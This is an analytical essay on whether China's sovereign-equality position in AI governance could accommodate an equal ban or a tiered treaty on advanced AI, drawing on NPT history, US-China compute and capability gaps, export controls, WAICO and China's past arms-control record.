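# China's Sovereign-Equality Position and Whether It Fits an Equal Ban or a Tiered Treaty on Advanced AI

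## The two treaty designs and China's place in AI

China's government holds that every state has an equal right to develop artificial intelligence (AI), that states should write the rules for it through the United Nations, and that cutting a country off from the technology is illegitimate. This position rests on sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size or power. Some researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and they have proposed two kinds of treaty to prevent it. One would let a few states keep developing the most dangerous AI under rules while all the others abstain, and the other would ban it for everyone. Neither would achieve much without China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, so it matters which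 one Beijing could sign.

### The nuclear precedent

The best-known treaty with two classes of members is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had exploded its first bomb in 1964 but did not join the treaty until 1992. Because the cutoff date is fixed, no other state can qualify later. India exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

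The two classes have different duties. Article II forbids the non-nuclear states to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency on all their peaceful nuclear material. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to hand weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state build them. But the treaty does not forbid the five to build more of their own, and Article III does not require them to accept the same inspections. An amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so each of the five can block it.

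In return, the other states got two promises. Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination", and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no date by which the five must disarm. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which kept the two classes of states in place.

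### A tiered treaty and an equal ban

A tiered treaty on AI would likewise give different classes of states different permissions. Upper-tier states could keep developing the restricted technology, while lower-tier states would have to abstain, presumably in exchange for access to its safer uses. An equal ban would prohibit all states from developing the technology, under the same rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, has drafted an agreement based on limits to computing power. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter that some Chinese scientists signed, calls for a prohibition.

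Superintelligence in these proposals means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2026, the US government has also used the word for AI in general. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, applies it to the chips and servers that data centres already use.

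An example makes the difference between the designs concrete. Suppose a treaty restricts training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, above a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. (A compute threshold is a limit stated as the amount of computation used to train a model, or as the number of chips in one place.)

| State | Tiered treaty | Equal ban |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May train above the threshold, under agreed rules | May not |
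| China | May in the upper tier, may not in the lower | May not |
| Brazil | May not | May not |

The equal ban would still burden countries unequally. American companies would have to stop work they are already doing, while Brazil, which has no developer near the frontier, would give up an option it might never have used.

The difficulty for a tiered treaty is deciding which tier China belongs in. Negotiators would have to write a membership test, and AI has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. If they copied the NPT, they might admit to the upper tier every state in which a developer had trained a model above a computation threshold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, from the US company xAI, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, from China's Alibaba. It marks both estimates as speculative.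 On these figures, a threshold of 10^25 would admit both countries, but at 10^26 Grok 4 would qualify the United States while Qwen3-Max would fall short by a factor of almost seven. A choice that looks technical could therefore settle China's legal status. The threshold would also not track ability very well, since on Epoch AI's figures OpenAI's GPT-5 took about an eighth of Grok 4's computation and scored slightly higher.

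### How far behind China is

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides China's leading developers into large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is also a start-up. Most of these companies publish their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This has made Chinese models popular abroad, but it is a hard way to make money, and the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Still, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three frontier champions in the United States.

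Estimates of China's lag in AI differ partly because they measure different things. The broadest comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the frontier of that index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

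CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from school testing, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. It estimated both from results on 16 benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, a model eight months older. GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. Every 200 points on the scale triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

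DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight, even though CAISI is not a neutral party, because it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, also puts the US lead at eight months. McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and he published the essay before the US-Chinese summit of May 2026. He doesn't say how he measured the lead, so his figure can't count as a second finding alongside CAISI's. He wrote the essay to argue for tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months.

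In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer, in hacking skills. Both of the open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven behind in simulated attacks on whole computer networks. The institute warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results. It also did not know whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two American models had made in April 2026. The first evidence suggests that they have not. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test found Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models on cyber tasks.

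Chinese state media prefer a different measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the performance gap has shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a similar figure based on scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. On this kind of rating scale, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. Voters like the two models' answers almost equally, but the Chinese model could still be many months behind on hard problems.

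The latest estimates suggest a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and gives its own estimate of up to nine. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although a recent change in the firm's method had put the Chinese models somewhat further behind. Six to nine months seems a fair summary of the gap in general ability.

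### Computing power and export controls

The gap in computing power is much larger. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power in total as China, which would give China about 6 percent of the two countries' combined amount. The 6 percent is rough because Heffernan, who traces the ratio to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes it as an advantage in training compute specifically. China can have more computing power than it produces because its companies also buy American chips, smuggle them, and rent time on them in other countries.

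The same analysis, in Heffernan's account, asks why a 16-fold disadvantage has not put China further behind. By itself it should mean a lag of about 13 months. Distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a better one, wins back roughly half of that. If this is right, China's place near the frontier rests partly on access to American models as well as American chips, and Washington is trying to restrict both. (China's embassy has called the accusation that Moonshot used distillation and restricted chips entirely unfounded.)

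Export controls are national rules that restrict the sale of goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these limits a year later. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened them for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China, but now they decide case by case. The seller must show, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait and that China receives no more than half as many units of the product as the United States. Officials still presume refusal for more powerful chips.

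Under these rules, Chinese companies could still rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand that they could not import. On 16 November 2026, as President Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, his administration issued a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides China-based companies with computing power above a set amount. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives that amount as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is very few for a company training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying American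 company. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes the meeting as warm despite the dispute over chips.

The tightening may go further or partly reverse. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until January 2027, while three House committee chairmen want to add four more export-control bills to the annual defence law, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. The tightening already seems to be having some effect. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it doesn't have enough chips.

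### Neither a "have" nor a "have-not"

The NPT plainly placed China among the states permitted to have nuclear weapons. In AI, China's place depends on whether one counts models or chips. Only American companies build better models than Chinese companies do, and a treaty that treated China like Brazil would give up on the second most important developer in the world. Yet China makes a small fraction of the chips needed for AI, and a foreign government decides how many more it may buy or rent. Opinion in Washington is also unsettled. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

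What a tiered treaty would mean to Beijing therefore depends on whether it put China beside the United States or with everyone else. Beside the United States, China would hold a privilege that its own doctrine of equal rights seems to rule out. With everyone else, it would have to renounce, by treaty, a technology in which it is less than a year behind. An equal ban avoids the choice of tier, but it would also require China to stop. Whether China could accept any of these three arrangements depends first on what it means by equality.

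## What China means by equality in AI governance

In September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, set out his government's position at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he wanted AI governance to uphold sovereign equality and ensure the right of all countries to develop AI, "with equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits". Ma made four different claims in that sentence, and a treaty could satisfy some of them while violating others.

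Equal legal standing means that no state ranks above another in law. Equal voice means that every state takes part in writing the rules. An equal right to develop and use AI means that no country may shut another out of the technology. A fair share of benefits means that training, tools and computing power also reach countries that cannot build their own AI.

If the United States and China drafted a ban on superintelligence on their own and then invited everyone else to sign, the ban would respect states' equal standing by binding them all alike, but most would have had no voice in it. If an assembly with one vote per state instead agreed to let only two countries train the largest models, every state would have had a voice, but nearly all would have given up the right to develop.

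### How the claims built up

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN then asked the Secretary-General to circulate it in the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Beijing therefore intended it for other governments from the start.

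The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, power or social system. The mention of social systems matters because a club of democracies would exclude China on that ground. Beijing also opposes "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The initiative names no country, but American export controls plainly fit the description.

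Beijing also asks for equal rules for all countries, which is a claim about legal standing. It asks for more representation for developing countries, but not for equal representation. The benefits it has in mind are assistance to developing countries and AI technology that anyone can use on open-source terms. It also wants consensus "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". That phrase is in tension with equal rules, because a government that disliked a common limit could cite it to keep its own practice.

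In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, promoted by China, on helping poorer countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure, which the UN calls capacity-building. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, says the Assembly adopted it by consensus. Sharing benefits thus seems to be the easiest of the four claims for other governments to accept, at least in a non-binding resolution. A year after the resolution, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang used the World AI Conference in Shanghai to propose a new international AI body.

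Beijing strengthened its claim to an equal voice in September 2025, when Xi launched the Global Governance Initiative, a general programme for reforming international institutions. The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* defines sovereign equality as, among other things, the right of all countries to participate, make decisions and benefit "as equals" in global governance. Ma applied this to AI at the UN the same month. In two years Beijing had gone from asking for more voice for developing countries to asking for equal decision-making by all countries. The paper's definition also includes freedom from outside interference in domestic affairs, which would be an obstacle to any treaty with foreign inspectors.

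China's State Council Information Office turned the programme into a white paper (an official policy statement), *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, in June 2026. The white paper calls sovereign equality the "supreme norm" of relations between states and says AI governance should proceed in a spirit of openness, shared outcomes and equal rights. It says countries should "deliberate" as equals, whereas the concept paper says they should make decisions as equals. This is probably not a retreat, because the white paper also calls for "collective decision-making among all countries".

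The word "equal" does not appear in the official English version of Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, although he spoke of a "just and equitable" system. He asked for a framework based on consensus and warned against "new historical injustice in AI". He also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

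The table sorts the main texts by the claims they contain. The last row is the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the body Li had proposed.

| Text | Legal standing | Voice in making rules | Right to develop and use AI | Share of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Equal rules for all countries | More voice for developing countries | Equal rights to develop and use AI | Assistance, open-source technology |
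| Global Governance Initiative, September 2025 | Equal respect for every state's sovereignty | Equal part in decisions | Free choice of development path, without mention of AI | Equal benefit from global governance |
| Ma's UN statement, September 2025 | Sovereign equality | Equal participation and decision-making | Right of all countries to develop AI | Equal benefits |
| White paper, June 2026 | Sovereign equality as the supreme norm | Equal participation and deliberation | Equal rights in AI governance | Shared outcomes, help in closing the AI divide |
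| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | No country's security above another's | Rules by consensus | AI not to be one country's "solo performance" | Training, application centres, weather warnings |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Membership open to all states | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Non-discriminatory environment for development | Wider access to AI technology and services |

### An equal right is not an equal prohibition

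Beijing does not call for a universal ban on any kind of AI in any of these texts. It objects that some countries have less access to the technology than others, and it proposes giving those countries more. Even on military AI, where a call for a ban would be least surprising, the white paper calls only for a "prudent" approach, human control over weapon systems and the prevention of an arms race.

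The texts do not rule out an equal ban either. A right can have limits, as the right to peaceful nuclear energy does under the NPT. A treaty could likewise affirm every country's right to develop AI while forbidding all of them to develop superintelligence. This would satisfy the literal demand for equal rules. But it would make states equal by restricting the most advanced ones, and so far Beijing has only asked for equality by giving less advanced states more. Chinese diplomats could cite the texts to defend a ban their government had already decided to support, but the texts don't show that it would support one.

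A tiered treaty is harder to reconcile with the wording. Lower-tier states would not have equal rights to develop AI, and the treaty would not apply equal rules. It would also closely resemble the "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements" that the concept paper asks multilateral institutions to avoid.

In the 2023 initiative, Beijing calls for "tiered and category-based management" of AI as part of a testing system that assigns AI systems to levels of risk. These tiers differ from those of a tiered treaty, which sorts states by what it permits them to do. Under a risk-based scheme, a program that recommends films might need no approval, while one that helps to run a power grid might need extensive testing. The same requirements would apply whether the developer was Chinese, American or Brazilian.

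Tiered management of AI could include an equal ban if governments agreed on a scale of risk and put superintelligence in a top category that no country may build. The EU's AI Act works somewhat like this, since it sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits a few of them outright. The initiative's wording would allow such a category, though nothing in it suggests that Beijing had one in mind.

### What limits Beijing accepts

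China has asked for human control over AI in every phase of this diplomacy. The 2023 initiative makes developers responsible for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control" and for building technology that others can review, monitor and trace. In Shanghai, Xi repeated this demand and said governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China's head of state has therefore publicly acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI, which both treaty designs are meant to address.

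Xi has not proposed halting any AI development. The texts contain no compute threshold, no finding that would require a developer to halt, and no body that could check whether it had. In his speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and his other themes were innovation and wider use. Beijing's enthusiasm for open-source AI would also complicate a strict limit. Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its weights are published, so a treaty on dangerous models would have to restrict open release, which Beijing presents as a gift to the developing world.

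Beijing has said more about where governments should discuss limits. In 2023 it supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, whose work would include security. Supporting talks did not commit it to obey such an institution. It also preferred a gradual approach and decisions by consensus. If consensus means that any state can block a rule, the limits can be no stricter than the most reluctant state will accept.

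Immediately after asking for human control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026) note in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that this is a longstanding Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology. The white paper makes the complaint more explicit, stating that some countries stretch national security to "suppress and contain" the progress of others.

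The two passages suggest that Beijing could defend, in its own terms, limits that other states helped to agree and that applied to a dangerous kind of system wherever it was. A limit that one government imposes on another country's companies meets neither condition. A cap on large computing clusters is a harder case. It might be a genuine safeguard against loss of control, but if it let existing clusters stand, it would also preserve a 16-fold American advantage in computing power. Xi objected only to overstretching national security, so he presumably accepts some appeals to it, but he gave no test for which appeals are acceptable.

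### WAICO

WAICO is an institution based on some of these ideas. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

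Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the full list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, with 16 countries under Asia (including Russia), 13 under Africa, five under Latin America and the Caribbean and three under Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own.

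Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. Under the agreement, WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to all, create a non-discriminatory environment for its development, close the gap between countries and deal with risks together. Its tasks include matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. It may work only on civilian AI. None of the tasks Magliveras lists involves inspecting developers or prohibiting any of their activities, so members would have to give WAICO quite different powers before it could enforce either an equal ban or a tiered treaty.

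The organisation's decision rules are more equal than those of many international bodies. Its members meet each year in a Council, which needs two thirds of them present and tries to decide by consensus. If consensus fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. With the original 29 members, the Council would need at least 20 present, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3.) According to Magliveras, China has no permanent privilege or veto, so the other members could outvote it. China's influence will come from having proposed the organisation, hosting it and having by far the strongest AI industry among its members.

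The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so. Russia's government has also accepted it, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* ("Russia has become a co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization") on the Russian business site Клерк.ру. The site gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Magliveras worries about WAICO starting with three members and few others joining, because its quorum would then be two.

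### The veto, rare earths and a body outside the UN

China asks for equal decision-making, so it has to explain why it holds a veto on the UN Security Council. It is one of five permanent members, any of which can block the Council's substantive decisions, whatever the other 14 members want. In the white paper, China presents its permanent seat as a duty that it faithfully fulfils. It supports more seats or influence for developing countries, with priority for Africa. It also complains that "a certain major power" has blocked Council resolutions, but does not propose to limit or abolish the veto.

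Beijing has a fair legal argument that the UN Charter contains both the principle of sovereign equality and the veto, and that every member accepted both by joining. States can be equal in legal standing and still agree to give some of them special powers. But by arguing this, Beijing gives up the stronger claim of equal decision-making. If an AI treaty left enforcement to the Security Council, China and the United States could each veto action against themselves. Even an equal ban would then be harder to enforce against these two countries, which are the most able to break it, than against a country without a veto, such as Brazil.

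China accepts unequal obligations in other areas. In the white paper, it endorses nuclear non-proliferation regimes, in which it has a privileged place, and the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which asks more of rich countries than of developing ones. Its idea of equality therefore allows different obligations when China considers the difference justified.

China's own export controls are harder to defend. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and much other advanced equipment. That October its commerce ministry announced wider controls that covered rare-earth technology and some goods made abroad, and singled out uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. China suspended the October rules for a year in November, during a truce with Washington. By July 2026 it had also restricted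 exports to American defence firms in response to US sanctions on technology companies, according to a headline that accompanied Ng and Chan's report.

Beijing can reply that it acted in self-defence against a country that had restricted its access to technology first. Governments often accept retaliation as a way to make the other side stop. But the 2023 initiative condemns unilateral coercive measures without an exception for retaliation, and a licence rule that covers goods made in third countries burdens states that had done nothing to China. The controls show most clearly that Beijing uses access to technology as leverage when it can. They also weaken its claim that the practice is illegitimate in itself, which leaves it objecting to being the target, an ordinary interest but a weaker principle.

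WAICO may be inconsistent with Beijing's promises about the UN. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN on a new institution for AI, and the concept paper disclaims any wish to build "another framework outside the current international system". Yet WAICO is not a UN body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". A precedent is the International Organization for Mediation, which 33 countries founded in Hong Kong in 2025. China led its creation and describes it as a complement to existing courts.

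Beijing has a fairly good reply to the charge that it is bypassing the UN. States may found organisations outside the UN without opposing it, and Magliveras reports that WAICO's functions include promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI. Ma had already said that he wanted WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue to strengthen each other. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. His support doesn't make WAICO a UN institution, but it makes the charge harder to sustain. Magliveras adds that the UN's own initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI, so a country that wanted such rules had little reason to rely on them.

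A better reason for doubt is how WAICO might use its influence. If its members adopt common standards before bringing them to the UN, countries outside WAICO will face a proposal that already has dozens of votes. China would then have done more than any other country to write the rules, while following every procedure.

### Rhetoric for the Global South?

Critics suspect that China uses the language of equality for this purpose. Maciej Gaca reads the white paper as a shift from seeking recognition for the Chinese model to claiming the right to set rules. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, Britain and India. He also read Xi's speech as a signal to developing countries that China can be a reliable partner. SESEC compares WAICO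 to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether WAICO's members will get real pluralism or adopt standards led by China.

The benefits are modest, which gives the critics some support. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) notes that the white paper contains no major new financial commitments. Xi later promised 5,000 training places, or 1,000 a year. That is between seven and eight a year per country if China spread them evenly over the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister used the Shanghai conference to ask for broader access to advanced models and computing power. China can provide access to models through its open-weight releases, which are a real benefit and cost the recipients little, but it is poorly placed to provide computing power while its own companies are short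 of chips.

But China's message can serve its interests and still be sincere, or at least binding in practice. Chatham House accepts that the appeal to developing countries responds to real grievances about who writes international rules, and it argues that Beijing wants to reshape the UN system rather than replace it. China's claim to an equal right to develop AI has also stayed much the same since 2023, while American policy on chips has moved back and forth. A country subject to export controls would naturally want that right.

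If the critics are right that China has used the language of equality to win partners, that language could also constrain Beijing, because China would risk losing their support by abandoning it. If China joined the United States in the upper tier of an AI treaty, nearly all the other 37 signatories of WAICO would be in the lower tier. Beijing would then have to persuade them to accept the kind of arrangement it had spent three years telling them to reject.

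## How China has treated unequal treaties and universal bans

China has made a similar reversal once before. In 1963 it publicly called a nuclear treaty among the great powers a fraud, but in 1992 it joined the NPT as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Beijing's record on these and other treaties is better evidence than its speeches of what it will accept in the name of equality, because joining or refusing a treaty usually means giving something up.

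### From the test ban to the NPT

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Beijing rejected it six days later. Taiwan Today, a Taiwanese magazine, quotes the Chinese statement as calling the treaty a "dirty fraud" that legalised the three powers' continued manufacture, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons.

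China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes Beijing's alternative in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Every country, nuclear or not, would promise never to use, make, test, trade or stockpile nuclear weapons, and would destroy any it already had. Four measures would come first: dismantling foreign military bases, creating nuclear-free zones in four regions, ending all trade in the weapons and the data needed to make them, and stopping all tests, including underground ones. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to the world's heads of government in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed.

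The treaty that Beijing denounced had no tiers. Any state could join, and it banned the same tests for everyone. It was unequal only in effect, because the three powers had already tested extensively in the atmosphere and China had not tested at all. China had also privately warned Moscow not to sign away China's right to make atomic weapons.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, China (1964) said the American nuclear threat had forced it to develop the weapon, and that it would not have needed to if other countries had accepted a complete prohibition. It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

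Beijing had given up very little by proposing a total ban. China had no bombs to destroy, the three powers were not going to agree, and the first steps would have removed American bases from Asia. That doesn't prove the proposal was insincere, but Beijing was building the bomb while it argued for an equal ban, so its support for the ban did not reliably predict what it would do.

Beijing then rejected the NPT as a discriminatory attempt by the two superpowers to keep their monopoly, even though the 1964 test had earned China a place in the treaty's upper tier. Part of the reason may be that the government in Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971 and had signed the NPT in China's name.

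When China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992, the treaty had the same text and the same two classes of member as when China had rejected it, so China's own circumstances must have changed. By then it had hydrogen bombs and missiles that could reach the United States, and the treaty let it keep both, so it had to give up little by joining. It had also been gradually accepting other nuclear agreements. A treaty list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1988, a convention on protecting nuclear material in 1989 and a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed in 1991.

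The timing probably owed more to diplomacy. Premier Li Peng announced the decision "in principle" in August 1991 to Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first leader of a major Western-aligned power to visit since the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported that France had already announced it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five nuclear powers outside the treaty. Li said joining would promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, the same goal Beijing had cited when it condemned the 1963 treaty.

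Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) brought China into the small group of states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. *US Hosted Dinner for NPT Nuclear Weapon States* (Burk, 1992), a memo from the US arms-control agency, describes a September 1992 dinner where American, British and Russian officials briefed China and France on plans for the 1995 conference that would extend the treaty. In exchange for membership, China gave up the freedom to help other states build nuclear weapons, as American officials believed it had helped Pakistan.

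China now defends the NPT's division between nuclear-weapon states and other states. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Nuclear Non-proliferation by Delegation of China* (2025) calls the treaty's contribution to preventing proliferation "irreplaceable". A white paper published that November, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), condemns the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Beijing objects because the plan would transfer weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. China's own forces are growing, and the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that the white paper gives only limited explanation of this "large-scale strategic build-up".

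### Bans that apply to everyone

China has accepted several treaties that ban a weapon for all states alike. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. By its own account, it had already ended a small chemical weapons programme, so the second ban took away little military capability. China also gained from that convention, which obliges Japan to pay for destroying the large quantities of chemical weapons its army left in China in 1945. In the white paper, Beijing complains that Japan has missed four deadlines.

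The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China accepted in 1998, is more instructive because China gave up a weapon that its industry could make. A Chinese arms company had been advertising such a laser only a few years earlier. But the protocol forbids only the use and transfer of these weapons, so states may still develop them.

China gave up more by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, than by signing any other equal ban. It continued testing while diplomats negotiated the treaty in Geneva. When China exploded a device on 8 June 1996, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the test and declared support for a test ban in the same document, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996). China tested again on 29 July, began a moratorium the next day, and in September became the second country to sign the treaty,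 after the United States.

China made concessions in negotiating the CTBT. It dropped its demand for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and settled for a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve an on-site inspection. It also accepted a permanent disadvantage in test data, since it had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. The CTBT therefore shows that China can agree to stop testing while it is behind, at least once it has finished the tests it most needs.

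China's acceptance of the test ban needs two qualifications. First, China treated the unequal NPT as a condition for the equal test ban. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs later called the indefinite extension of the NPT an important prerequisite for the CTBT. China gave up testing only after nearly all other countries had promised, without a time limit, not to acquire the bomb. Second, China has still not ratified the CTBT after 30 years. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, including China and the United States, which hasn't ratified it either. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and it says it has kept its testing moratorium, but it has avoided ratifying before the United States does.

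China rejected the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the equal ban that most resembles its own 1963 proposal. The treaty, which 122 states adopted in July 2017, forbids every party from making, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. China did not take part in the negotiations, and in October 2018 it joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in a statement opposing the treaty.

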